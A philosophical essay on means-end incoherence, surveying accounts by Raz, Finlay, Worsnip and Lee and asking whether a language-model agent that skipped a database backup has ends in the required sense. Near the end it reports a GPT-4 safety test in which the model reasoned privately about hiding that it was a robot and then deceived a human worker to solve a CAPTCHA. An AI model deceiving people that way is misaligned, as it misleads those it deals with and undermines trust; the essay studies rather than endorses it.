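These accounts are about people, so applying them to a language model extends them. We can suppose for now that the software agent that skipped the backup was means-end incoherent.

On Raz's view, any reason to make the backup comes from the value of the company's records, not from the agent's end. The company has such a reason. Whether the agent has it too depends on whether a program can respond to reasons, and giving it the task doesn't settle that. Developers can still evaluate how well the agent carries out what it has decided, and they can use Raz's distinction between irrationality and clumsiness to do so. People who drop things fail to achieve their ends, but their rational capacities are not at fault. The agent's failure would have been clumsiness of this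 kind if it had tried to make the backup and the command had crashed.

Way's and Bratman's reasons are harder to apply to artificial agents. An agent that has ended its turn is no longer monitoring its progress, so it may have no attention to waste. If it had instead worked on the migration all night without a backup, it would have wasted computing time, but the company would have paid for that. The cost would give the company a reason to want a coherent agent. It would give the agent a reason only if the waste mattered to it or it had some other reason to care about the company's costs. Bratman's reason depends on self-governance being worth having. A model's goals usually come from other people, but employees' goals often do too, so that isn't decisive. Bratman's reason would still require an argument that it is valuable for a model to govern itself, and operators who want to be able to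 correct the model might dispute that.

Kolodny's account requires less, because it needs only beliefs about reasons, not actual reasons. Before a migration, an agent might write "I should make a backup first" and then not make one. The agent went against its own judgment if the sentence expressed a belief about what it had reason to do, but the sentence may only have reproduced the way people usually write about migrations, in which case there was no judgment to go against.

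The accounts based on guaranteed failure assume the least about the agent. If the agent intended to complete the migration and believed that the backup was indispensable, but did not intend to make it, then either the migration would fail or the belief was false, even if nothing matters to the agent and it has no reasons. Brunero's account adds that an intention produces pressure towards the means once someone points out that the agent does not yet intend them. A user could therefore tell the agent that it has not decided to make the backup and watch what it does. If it ran the backup command, that would be some evidence that it had intended to complete the migration, though it might only be treating the remark as a new instruction. If it agreed that the backup was indispensable, repeated that it would complete the migration, and again did nothing, that would be evidence that it had never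 intended to complete it.

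## Whether anyone can hold an end and knowingly refuse the means

A person is means-end incoherent only if they really have an end, agree that a step is indispensable to it, and still don't take the step. Broome's example was the man who intends to live but sits singing in the burning hotel. Several philosophers deny that anyone could be in exactly this state. If they are right, every apparent case has some other explanation. A natural one is that the person never had the end, which is what people conclude about friends who announce every January that they are going to learn Italian and never start.

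### Why attributing an end involves expecting the means

One general reason for doubt comes from how we find out what others believe and want. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, began with chess-playing computers. Even then, the best of them were too complicated for an opponent to predict from the program's instructions, let alone the physics of the machine. The opponent did better to treat the computer as having goals, such as checkmate, and information about the board, and to work out the most rational move given both. Dennett called this the intentional stance. We take it towards animals too. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese, because we assume it wants to eat and to avoid the cat.

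These predictions depend on assuming that the mouse is mostly rational. If we say only that it wants cheese and has a belief about where the cheese is, without assuming that mice do what serves their desires, we have no reason to expect it to go one way rather than the other. Dennett makes this point mainly about beliefs and what follows from them, but it applies equally to ends and means, so attributing an end to an agent is partly expecting it to take the means.

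Dennett left open whether chess computers *really* have beliefs and desires, since the predictions are the same whatever we call these states. Interpretationism is the stronger view that a system has whatever beliefs and ends best make sense of its behaviour. On that view, having an end partly consists in behaving in ways that the end makes sense of, so an agent's repeated failure to take the means is more than evidence that it lacks the end.

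When a single prediction about a person turns out wrong, Dennett says, we first suppose that they lacked some information or care about something less than we thought. We question their rationality only if that doesn't work. In extreme cases, we stop explaining the person by their beliefs and goals and rely on patterns we have observed in their responses. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant managing a patient who compulsively resists every suggestion. So if a woman says that she intends to renew her passport but doesn't decide to send off the form, we would first suppose that she has the deadline wrong or that the trip matters less to her than she says.

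We can nearly always find an explanation of this sort. Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), asks what behaviour would show that a man believes there is life on Mars. Saying "Yes" when asked would show this only if he understood English, made the sound intentionally and was responding to the meaning of the question. Each condition we add brings in another mental state. Davidson concludes that beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only in combination with further attitudes, without limit. So one omission can't prove that an agent lacks an end or that it is incoherent, because some further attitude might account for what happened.

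Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?* (2018), argues that to interpret people we need only assume that their attitudes tend to fit together. Many readers took Davidson to mean that we have to interpret people as believing what is true and pursuing what is good, which would be a strange assumption to make about human beings. Suppose we know that Tim intends to drink a beer, and we see him heading for the fridge. We conclude that he thinks there is beer in the fridge, not that he thinks the only beer is in the garage. We can conclude this even if he shouldn't be drinking, for example because he is missing a child support hearing.

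These arguments make it hard to believe in an agent that has many ends and never takes the means to any of them. But they allow for one that usually takes the means but once knowingly doesn't. Ruling that out requires an argument about what it is to have a single intention.

### Finlay's argument that nobody can do it

Finlay's *Against All Reason?* (2009) gives an argument of this kind. He thinks a genuine command of reason must be one that people can violate and can reasonably be expected to follow. He starts with the rule that people ought to take the means to whatever they desire, and revises it wherever it is too demanding. For example, someone may value world peace but believe that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. It would be unreasonable to demand that this person either start killing or stop valuing peace, so the rule should apply to what people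 intend, not what they value. And someone who trips over their own shoelaces while trying to take the means is clumsy, not irrational, so the rule should require only that people *intend* the means.

Finlay ends up with a version of the wide-scope principle. He grants that nobody could reasonably object to this, but he argues that nobody can violate it:

1. What we intend is always to do something. So to intend an end is to intend to act in the way that will bring it about.
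2. To intend the necessary means to an end is also to intend to act in the way that will bring it about. So anyone who intends the end intends the necessary means, whatever that turns out to be.
3. To intend something is for your deliberation to tend to keep track of it as circumstances change.
4. If you believe that doing M is the necessary means, then in keeping track of the necessary means you will keep track of doing M.
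5. So if you intend the end and believe that doing M is the necessary means, you intend to do M.

Steps 3 and 4 answer an obvious objection, that someone might intend "whatever is necessary" without intending the particular thing they believe to be necessary. To illustrate it, Finlay imagines someone who turns on a light so as not to step on a kitten in the dark, knowing that this will also startle the fish. Turning on the light and startling the fish are the same action, but the person intends only the first. If the bulb had blown, they would have looked for a torch, not for another way to startle the fish. Finlay replies that beliefs about means differ from this case because they pick out the feature of an action that leads to the end, which is the feature we keep track of, and nobody would say that startling the fish was the means to seeing the kitten.

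If this is right, the man in the hotel does not intend to live. Finlay also thinks the instrumental principle seems undeniable because it is a requirement we can't fail to meet.

Finlay supports the argument by re-examining the standard examples. A smoker who has resolved to quit can have another cigarette today without giving up his end, since he can still quit tomorrow. A real violation would require him to light up after a certain moment while still intending never to smoke after that moment. Finlay says he can't imagine this. It is much easier to imagine that the smoker has abandoned his resolution or replaced it with a new one ("this will be the last"). The smoker might also deceive himself about what he resolved, telling himself that the moment hasn't yet arrived in the Pacific time zone. Korsgaard's example is a woman who is determined to get over her fear of roller coasters but walks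 away in terror when her turn comes. Finlay says she is no longer determined to ride when she walks away.

These descriptions of the smoker and the woman are plausible, but the general argument has a gap, because a disposition can exist without showing itself. A fragile glass, for example, may never break if it is packed well. Wooram Lee (2020), in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, notes that Peter Railton and T. M. Scanlon both rely on this point. They hold that intending an end disposes people to give it weight in later reasoning, but that the disposition may not operate on a particular occasion.

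Finlay could answer that the man in the hotel has the tendency to keep track of going through the window, and therefore intends to go through it. But Finlay also holds that to intend to do something now is to be trying to do it, and the man isn't trying. If intentions are only tendencies, the man could intend to escape without trying to, so his sitting there singing doesn't show that he lacks the intention. But if intending to act now includes trying, a tendency to keep track of the means isn't enough for intending the means, and step 5 doesn't follow.

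Finlay also discusses cases where people lose sight of an end they intend, either because they are thinking about something else or because strong feelings make them overlook it. He suggests that these lapses may be failures of memory, not practical failures. He also suggests that we may be speaking loosely when we say that people still have the intention at such moments. The second suggestion is hard to accept, because it implies that a woman who has decided to emigrate strictly speaking stops intending to whenever she thinks about lunch.

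### Worsnip's test of full transparency

Worsnip agrees with much of what lies behind Finlay's argument but thinks the argument goes too far. He holds that people can be means-end incoherent as long as they don't have the whole combination clearly in view.

Worsnip defines a set of attitudes as incoherent if part of what it is to have those attitudes is that one tends to give up at least one of them under full transparency. Full transparency means knowing, and consciously believing, that one has all the attitudes in question. It excludes self-deception and any division of the mind that keeps the attitudes apart, but it doesn't require the agent to recognise that the attitudes are incoherent. For simplicity, Worsnip counts the lack of an intention as an attitude, which one "gives up" by forming the intention.

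In his main example, you know that your friend's partner is cheating on her and that she will soon find out. You think it would be better for both of you if she heard it from you, so you intend to tell her. You believe that today is your last chance and that the only way to tell her is to call, but you don't intend to call.

In one version of the story, your mind is *fragmented*. You intend to tell her, and you know that you would have to call today to do it, but you never put the two together. Perhaps you steer your thoughts away from the subject because the call would be awkward. If asked afterwards, you would be wrong to deny that you had intended to tell her or that you had known you had to call. You were incoherent, in a way that most people will recognise from their own lives.

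In the other version, you are fully aware of what you intend and believe. You say that you absolutely intend to tell her, that the only way is to call today, and that you have no intention of calling. Worsnip thinks we would naturally take this as a joke. If you meant it, you would be confused about what an intention is, because part of intending an end is being disposed, once all of this is clear to you, either to intend the means or to revise one of your other attitudes.

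The same speech makes sense if we replace "intend" with "wish". You could say that you wish you could be the one to tell her, that this would mean calling today, and that you aren't going to call. We might think you should call, but we wouldn't find what you said puzzling. Any theory has to distinguish intending from wishing, and Worsnip's answer is that a wish can survive the clear recognition that one isn't going to take the means, but an intention can't. That is why there is a requirement to intend the means to what you intend, but no such requirement for everything you wish for.

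One might object that people can report being incoherent while fully aware of it. Worsnip replies that every informative theory of intention or belief implies that some people misreport their own attitudes, so this isn't a special problem for his theory. The reply is fair, but it makes his claim about intentions difficult to test. If someone refuses the means while fully aware of the conflict, Worsnip can always say that she has only a wish. To check this, we need other ways to distinguish intentions from wishes. For example, someone who intends to tell her friend will treat the question of whether to do so as settled, and might turn down an invitation for that evening because she expects to be comforting her friend.

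Worsnip relaxes his account for another kind of case. People quite often believe they ought to do something, have this clearly in mind, and don't intend to do it. He still wants to call this incoherent, so he allows that incoherence comes in degrees. The tendency to revise may be so strong that nothing can block it, or weak enough that something sometimes does. He places means-end incoherence among the stronger cases, but says that someone who thought the tendency could be blocked there too would still hold a version of his view.

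In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Worsnip describes incoherence in terms of "a disposition" to revise at least one of the attitudes involved. Kiesewetter, in *Review of Fitting Things Together*, sees an advantage in this account because it explains why we feel pressure to reinterpret people who seem incoherent. It also explains why some people really are incoherent, since circumstances can defeat a disposition and full transparency is often missing.

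Some experimental evidence counts against Worsnip's general account. Daoust (2022), in *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, uses a 1983 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman called Linda, who had majored in philosophy and been concerned with social justice as a student, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Even when participants had to compare the two directly, more than 80 per cent ranked the second higher. Daoust argues that their judgments must have been transparent to them, and that people therefore have no essential tendency to revise such judgments.

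Worsnip could deny that breaking this rule of probability is incoherent in his sense, but as Daoust points out, many philosophers in this debate think it is. The study is less of a problem for Worsnip's account of means and ends. The participants probably missed the conflict because seeing it takes a step of reasoning about probability. Someone who believes that she will tell her friend only if she now intends to call, and is aware that she doesn't intend to call, needs hardly any further reasoning to see the conflict. Still, the study suggests that people can be aware of two attitudes without seeing that they conflict.

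Worsnip's account may also be too strict about attitudes that people aren't thinking about. Way (2022), in a review of *Fitting Things Together*, considers someone who believes one thing, believes that a second thing follows, and has never formed a belief about the second. If she would form it as soon as she considered her two beliefs together, Worsnip's account seems to count her as incoherent already. But many philosophers think that coherence doesn't require us to believe everything that follows from our beliefs. Kiesewetter makes a related complaint about people who have just acquired a new attitude and need a moment to adjust the others. They seem perfectly rational, but Worsnip's account doesn't allow even brief incoherence to be rational.

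### Wooram Lee on attitudes in active use

Lee agrees with Finlay that nobody can violate the instrumental principle, but without denying that people can have attitudes that don't fit together. His argument relies on a distinction between attitudes in active use and attitudes that are merely stored. An attitude is in active use when it is performing its function in some task. For example, you use your belief that a friend lands at two when you work out when to leave for the airport. You keep that belief in storage while you are asleep or busy with something else. Being in use is different from being conscious. You can reason from a belief without being aware that you have it, and you can learn from a therapist that you have a belief without using it.

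The first part of the argument is that attitudes in active use always cohere. Lee imagines saying that he intends to visit a friend at three, that the only way to get there is to take a cab now, and that he doesn't intend to take one because he hates spending money on cabs. When asked whether he has given up the visit, he insists that he still intends to go. Like Worsnip, Lee thinks we can't make sense of this. He distinguishes it from merely having bad attitudes. We can condemn someone who intends to torture innocent people because we understand what it would be to have that intention, but we can't make enough sense of the speaker who refuses the cab to condemn him. Lee's explanation is that the speaker claims to have attitudes that nobody can have in active use together.

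The second part of the argument concerns stored attitudes, which Lee admits can be incoherent. A person might intend one thing and believe another without ever bringing the two together. Worsnip says that people in this situation violate the requirement, but Lee argues that it doesn't apply to them:

1. Coherence requirements have no exceptions. So if they applied to stored attitudes, it would be irrational in every case to have stored attitudes that are incoherent.
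2. Anyone who is irrational is open to personal criticism.
3. So if the requirements applied to stored attitudes, everyone whose stored attitudes are incoherent would be open to personal criticism.
4. But some of these people are not open to personal criticism.
5. So the requirements don't apply to stored attitudes.

If the requirements apply only to attitudes in active use, and those always cohere, nobody ever violates them. Lee concludes that the requirements are descriptions of how beliefs and intentions work, not norms.

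According to Premise 2, being irrational reflects badly on you as a person, just as being blameworthy does. Lee borrows an example from Nadeem Hussain, who argues with friends about whether their religious views are rational. If he told them they were irrational but there was nothing wrong with this, they could reasonably ask him to stop calling them irrational. The premise also explains why rationality doesn't require people to believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, since nobody could fairly expect them to.

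For premise 4, Lee describes someone who decides at midnight to make an omelette for breakfast, knowing that this means cracking eggs. In the morning they realize they are about to miss a conference deadline, work on their paper until noon, and never think about breakfast. To fit the definition of means-end incoherence exactly, the example would also need them to have a stored belief, at some point, that they must decide on the eggs *now*. Lee thinks this person is not to blame, and compares them to a tenant who doesn't hear a child drowning in the lake outside because they are listening to loud music through headphones. The tenant has normal hearing, but nobody could expect them to notice the child. Similarly, the person with the deadline is able to connect ends with means, but their work leaves them little chance to do so.

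One might answer that they are still slightly open to criticism. Lee replies that the lapse doesn't reflect their choices, values or character. If it happens because some automatic process that normally keeps attitudes up to date breaks down, it reflects on them no more than catching the flu does.

The omelette case is convincing, but fragmentation is not always so blameless. If you avoid thinking about your friend because you dread the call, your failure to connect the two attitudes does seem to reflect badly on you. Lee could reply that we are criticising you for avoiding the subject, not for the resulting combination of attitudes. He allows that people can violate requirements on how they reason and change their minds over time, and that they can fail to respond to their reasons.

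The second part of Lee's argument depends mostly on premise 2, as he acknowledges. Raz and Brunero treat incoherence as a malfunction in someone's attitudes, so on their accounts the person with the deadline could be incoherent without being to blame for anything. Lee replies that they would then have to explain why calling someone irrational sounds like more than pointing out a malfunction. But this dispute matters little for deciding whether someone has an end. Lee and Worsnip agree that the person at the computer may still intend to make an omelette, but disagree about whether to call that person irrational.

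### Distraction, rage and depression

Korsgaard listed distraction, rage and depression among the things that stop people from taking the means to their ends. She thinks such conditions make us irrational in five ways, and Finlay points out that in four of them the person becomes unaware of their reasons. That would make those failures theoretical rather than practical. But the three conditions don't all work in the same way.

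Distraction is easiest to explain by fragmentation. Suppose a woman intends to drive to her sister's by six. On the way, she is telling her passenger that, because of roadworks, they will make it only if she decides to turn off at this exit. Absorbed in her explanation, she drives past it. Finlay can say that she didn't realise driving on conflicted with her end. Worsnip can say that she was incoherent because she hadn't put her intention and her belief together. On either account, she still had the end, and she will probably be annoyed and look for somewhere to turn round.

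The case is harder for Lee because both attitudes seem to be in active use: the intention is guiding the driver's route, and the belief is guiding what she tells her passenger. Lee could reply that she isn't using the belief to decide where to drive, since in his own examples the person uses all the attitudes on a single question. His claim that attitudes in active use always cohere survives if it is restricted to such cases, but it then no longer covers attitudes that a person is using for different tasks at the same time.

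Rage can make people overlook something or stop caring about it. Finlay mentions a football player who commits a foul in anger and loses his team the game. Suppose the player believed that they would win only if he decided to keep his temper. If his anger made him forget this, he may have intended to win throughout. If he knew the foul would lose the game and didn't care, he seems to have given up the end while he was angry. Whether or not he was means-end incoherent, Finlay can still call him irrational in an everyday sense, because he acted on a fleeting passion against his more stable desires.

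Someone with depression can know what she needs to do and still not do it. For example, she might have a place in a treatment programme that she will keep only if she decides to phone and confirm in the few minutes before the office closes. The phone is next to her. She tells her brother that she is going to take the place, that she has to decide to phone now, and that she hasn't decided to. She still hasn't decided when the office closes.

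Finlay and Lee would say that at that moment she didn't really intend to take the place, however much she wished she could. Worsnip's stricter view leads to the same conclusion. Alternatively, she may not have believed that the programme would give her place away, or she may have intended to phone but been unable to make herself start. Finlay notes that terror can stop people from moving even when they are trying to, and he doesn't count this as instrumental irrationality because they do will the means. If depression can do something similar, her attitudes may have been coherent.

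Her guilt about not phoning doesn't settle whether she had the end. Raz thought that feelings of conflict, guilt and remorse could show that someone still has an end. Finlay answers that we can have these feelings about things we merely desire, or think we ought to have intended.

Her behaviour apart from the phone call is better evidence. Suppose she has arranged leave from work for the programme and keeps turning down invitations that would clash with it. The next morning she feels a little better and immediately phones to ask whether she can still come, without reconsidering whether she wants to. She seems to have had the end all along, while her depression blocked its usual effect. The only reason to say that she lost the intention for an evening and regained it overnight would be to protect the theory. The softer version of Worsnip's view describes her better. On that version, people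 can knowingly fail to intend the means to an end they have, but only because of something like a severe depression.

The man in the hotel is different, because Broome says nothing about what might be stopping him. If he isn't depressed, drunk or in shock, and keeps singing after someone explains everything to him, it is hard to see what could make it true that he intends to live.

### What one would have to find out

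An interpretationist needs to know how someone behaves on many occasions to decide whether they are incoherent or lack the end. If they usually take the means to this end and to others, the failure is more likely to be a lapse. The interpretationist would also have to check what information the person had, since Dennett considers ignorance as an explanation before irrationality.

On Finlay's argument, one has to ask whether, at the moment of failure, the person still intended the end and really thought that this step was necessary. A smoker who plans to quit tomorrow, for example, does not think that refusing a cigarette today is necessary. If the person did intend the end and think the step necessary, Finlay would conclude that they also intended the means and that something went wrong in carrying it out, never that they were means-end incoherent.

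On Worsnip's view, to judge whether someone has an end, one has to know whether they had all the relevant attitudes clearly in mind. If they didn't, one should find out what happens when they do. If they then take the means, they may well have had the end before. They may also have had it if they then give it up, since giving up an end is one way to become coherent. The evidence that someone lacks the end is strongest when they keep all the attitudes in mind, change nothing, and have nothing like depression to explain it. Lee would also want to know whether they were using the attitudes on the same question. To decide whether to criticise them, he would need to know whether anyone could fairly have expected them to make the connection.

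Pointing everything out to a person is an imperfect test of what she intends, because it can change her mind. If you remind a friend that she has to call today and she picks up the phone, she may have intended to tell the truth all along, or your reminder may have given her the resolve she lacked. What she did before the reminder, such as keeping the evening free, can help show which is true. So can what she says about her attitudes, though people can sincerely say "I intend to" when they have only a wish.

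## Whether a language model has ends in the required sense

Philosophers disagree about whether language models are the kind of thing that has intentions. If they aren't, the software agent that skipped its backup was never means-end incoherent, because it had no ends at all. This makes it different from the two human cases. The man in the hotel may not have intended to live, but he was capable of having intentions. The person who announces every January that they will learn Italian lacks that end but has many others.

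Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that models can't plausibly have them. If they are right, the agent's statement that it would complete the migration tonight had no literal meaning, so it didn't report an end. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the less drastic view that a model is like a library and even its new sentences get their meaning from what people have written. They think this view has trouble with cases where a model introduces a new name for a new thing, since no human text gave that name its reference. One explanation of how the name refers would be that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions of its own.

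But whether a model's words have meaning is a separate question from whether it has ends. Someone who reads French aloud without understanding it still has beliefs and desires, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Words might also refer to things without anyone intending them to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a theory on which a model's words refer because the model exploits a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if that theory is true, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally.

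### Representing the world and acting in it

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained separate programs, called probes, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's internal activity. The probes got only 1.7 per cent wrong. The model played just as well after an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

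A system can represent the world without having ends, as a street map does. Whether a model has ends depends on what it does. According to interpretationism, a system desires the goals that its actions promote, and believes whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Goldstein and Levinstein think that coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, fit this description fairly well. These agents break a job into parts, often write a list of steps and follow it, and try something else when a plan fails.

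They also describe several complications. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt, and each session starts without memory of earlier ones, though developers can give an agent notes that carry over. Training may also produce a patchwork of tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt's wording. They consider this sort of instability the most serious threat, because if a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see all its behaviour as promoting one goal.

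One reply is that each session produces a different agent. An agent playing chess with you today has the goal of winning, and has no interest in the poem the same model wrote for you yesterday. Another reply is that all the varied behaviour serves one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. But if pleasing the user is the agent's only end, the agent that skipped the backup might have been coherent. It could have promised to complete the migration because promises please people, without ever intending to complete it. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it remains open whether models have the dispositions that beliefs and desires require.

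### Five marks of an intention

Desires are not enough for means-end incoherence, which requires an intention. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has looked for states inside language models that play the role intentions play in people. In *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he describes five features of human intentions:

- *Directive function.* If you believe there is beer in the fridge, your belief should match what is in the fridge. If you intend to put beer in the fridge, you have to change what is in it to match your intention.
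- *Distality.* People can intend to do things in the distant future, such as retire.
- *Abstraction.* An intention can leave the details open, as when someone intends to get a well-paid job.
- *Commitment.* An intention settles on one of several incompatible options, and people don't usually reconsider it without a reason.
- *Planning.* Having an intention leads people to look for means to it and rules out plans that conflict with it.

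Williams compares two kinds of internal state with this list. The first kind is the function vector. Researchers found function vectors by showing models pairs of opposites such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", which models readily continue with more of the same kind. They isolated a pattern of activity that helps produce this behaviour. When they inserted the pattern into a model processing only the word "common", the model answered "rare".

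Williams's other candidates come from research by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "his hunger was like a starving rabbit". A state representing "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. A state for producing a rhyme also activated states for particular rhyming words, which is something like a step from end to means.

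These states resemble intentions least in commitment. States for other rhymes, such as "habit", were active at the same time and also influenced the line. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software picks one partly at random, so the couplet might end differently on another run. Williams describes such states as biasing the model towards an outcome without committing it to one. He concludes that they resemble intentions in some ways and not in others, and that the question "Do models have intentions?" may not have a yes-or-no answer.

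Commitment is the most important feature here because it distinguishes an end from something the agent merely wants. If the agent's state only biased it towards completing the migration, it was no more incoherent than someone who wants to finish a paper but goes to see a film. However, the couplet is a very small task, and a model may settle on a plan differently in a longer one. Once an agent has written that it will migrate the records tonight, that plan, and not the alternatives it could have written, becomes part of the text it continues from. The written plan could then settle what the agent will do, as the internal states in the rhyming example did not, but this depends on how strongly the plan controls the agent's next actions.

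### Two verdicts on the missing backup

Interpretationism and representationalism can differ over an agent that has an end but doesn't act on it. Shea explains why in *Representation and Agency* (2026). If goals and beliefs are patterns in a system's behaviour, as interpretationists hold, a system can have them only if its behaviour is coherent to some extent. If they are internal states, as representationalists hold, each could have its content independently of the others, and nothing guarantees that they will work together.

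Shea therefore thinks that philosophers who define agents by their internal states should also require coherence. An agent needs mechanisms that keep one action from undermining what it is trying to achieve with another. Someone at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to keep their friends' respect, but will achieve neither if they keep changing their mind about which matters more. Shea is mainly concerned with how agents balance several goals, but the contrast also applies to means and ends.

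Suppose we know only that the agent said it would complete the migration, called the backup indispensable, made no backup and finished its turn. An interpretationist has little reason to think that completing the migration was its end, because the end of writing a plausible plan makes better sense of what it did. Only a long record of completed jobs could change that conclusion.

A representationalist would look at the agent's internal states. One of them might have represented a completed migration and been of a kind that normally guides the agent's choice of commands. Perhaps a long series of error messages kept it from guiding that choice this time. The agent would then have had the end, and it would have been incoherent if it also had the belief and didn't intend to make the backup. This could be true even if the migration was the agent's first job.

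For the representationalist, an internal state must play the right role to count as an end. A state that wouldn't guide the agent's commands in any circumstances isn't an end, whatever it represents, but an end can fail to guide them on a particular occasion. Shea adds that incoherence becomes a greater danger as the mechanisms for choosing actions become more complex, and that a good deal of incoherence is normal in people. One failure therefore isn't a good reason to deny that a complex system is an agent.

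### Checking internal states against behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to have the easier task, because researchers can inspect every part of a model, which they can't do with a brain. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that inspection is enough. A probe may seem to find the state that marks a sentence as true when that state actually marks it as widely believed by experts. The two properties occur together so often that the probe may not distinguish them.

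Existing probes cannot easily distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for practical purposes. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. What people believe generally depends on the evidence and stays the same across situations, while what they accept also depends on what is at stake. To find out which attitude a model has, researchers would have to change the stakes and watch what it does.

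Friedman and Duede make a similar point about Williams's rhymes. People committed to one plan often keep another in reserve, and the reserve plan affects how they carry out the first. A traveller may intend to catch the early train but buy a ticket that is also valid on the later one. So the influence of "habit" on a line intended to end in "rabbit" doesn't show that the model has made no commitment. This is a fair reply, but it would be more convincing if the model switched to "habit" because "rabbit" had stopped working. In the couplet, the model can choose "habit" by chance even when "rabbit" would still work.

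According to Friedman and Duede, researchers should observe a model while varying its training or standing instructions, its prompts, its available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather alone. If researchers find a state that is active whenever the agent is working on a migration, it might represent the end of completing the migration or only the topic. If it represents the end, it should lead the agent to look for another way to make a backup when the usual command is missing. A state for the topic could be just as active while the agent wrote an essay about migrations.

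Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine evidence from behaviour and internal states to study an agent that navigates a grid. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more pessimistic, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either kind of evidence. Even if they are right, some attributions are better than others. If we attribute the end of completing the migration to the agent, we should expect it to make the backup when someone points out that it hasn't, and that prediction could turn out to be false.

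### Which thing has the end?

Means-end incoherence requires a single agent to intend an end, believe that some means is necessary for it, and not intend that means. If Ana intends to get the records migrated, and Ben believes that this requires a backup but doesn't intend to make one, neither is incoherent. To judge whether a language model is means-end incoherent, we therefore need to know what "the agent" refers to.

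A language model's trained network is the very large set of numbers that determines how the model responds to text. The network seems more likely to have general tendencies than particular ends, which would then belong to something else. One network serves many users at once, and may be migrating records for one company while helping another to cancel a migration. If it had all the ends that appear in its conversations, it would have countless conflicting ones.

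Another candidate is the character the model plays. Developers train chatbots to write as a helpful assistant, but the same network can write the part of a careless contractor in a story. If the contractor promises a backup and never gets round to it, the character may be means-end incoherent. That doesn't make the network incoherent, because the user may have asked for a careless contractor.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we are talking to "quasi-agents", a term that leaves open whether they have minds like ours. A quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, not the network or the computer that runs it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a discussion of Chalmers's view, compares it to an online shopping cart. Many computers around the world may run the cart, but it is still a real thing, and you can add a book to it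 today and find the book there tomorrow.

For a single night's work, the conversation together with its tools seems the best candidate for the agent, because it contains the stated end, the belief about the backup and the commands. For longer jobs, it may be better to include the notes kept between sessions. If each session is a new agent, Tuesday's agent can't be incoherent for neglecting what Monday's agent intended, unless it reads Monday's notes and adopts Monday's end as its own.

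Many systems also divide work between models. Suppose one model writes the plan, including the sentence about the backup, but passes only the instruction to migrate the records to a second model, which starts copying in a separate conversation. The planner believes that the backup is necessary, but it may reasonably expect the second model to make one. The second model has the end of migrating the records but lacks the belief that a backup is necessary. Neither model is incoherent, although the records are just as much at risk.

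One could say the whole system is incoherent, as people sometimes say of a company whose departments work against each other. Shea's full paper, *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), suggests a way to decide. Mechanisms that help a system achieve unity of purpose make it more of an agent. There is some reason, then, to treat the pair as one agent if the planner regularly checks and corrects the second model's work. If they only exchange a single message, it makes more sense to look for a fault in how they communicate.

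### Being given a goal and adopting it

Even if a conversation can have ends, the goal its user assigns may not be one of them. An employee whose manager asks for a report by Friday may say "of course" without intending to write one. But many of people's real intentions begin with someone else's request. Whether an assigned goal becomes the agent's own end depends on what the agent does with it after receiving it.

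One sign that an agent has adopted a goal is that it works out means nobody mentioned. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) describes a safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. The model asked a freelance worker for help. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal this, and then deceived the worker. People had given it the goal and prompted it to write down its reasoning, but it came up with the deception itself. Millière and Buckner think the case counts to some extent against the claim that models can't form intentions to communicate. A sceptic could reply that the model was only continuing a familiar kind of story about a robot in disguise.

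A behavioural test might help decide between these explanations. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition on which, roughly, a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when that outcome is already guaranteed. If you tell a chatbot that you are having a heart attack, it will tell you to call an ambulance. If you then say that one is on its way and the chatbot moves on to other advice, by this definition it intended to get you to call one.

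We could apply the same test to an agent preparing for a migration by telling it that a colleague has already completed the migration. An agent that intended to get the records moved should stop, whereas one that was only following the wording of its instructions might keep copying. The test is less useful for the agent that skipped the backup, because it had not begun anything it could stop. We would have to try the test on similar jobs that it did begin.

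### Failures that need no reasons to explain them

Some of an agent's failures may have nothing to do with its ends or beliefs. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare the puzzling behaviour of language models with behaviour that social scientists found strange when studying other cultures. Those social scientists had to decide how to understand the behaviour and whether it was ever appropriate to call it irrational. Browning and Theunissen recommend the pragmatic, pluralist approaches that came out of that work, which they think can help us see when a model's behaviour is irrational and when we can explain it better in non-rational terms.

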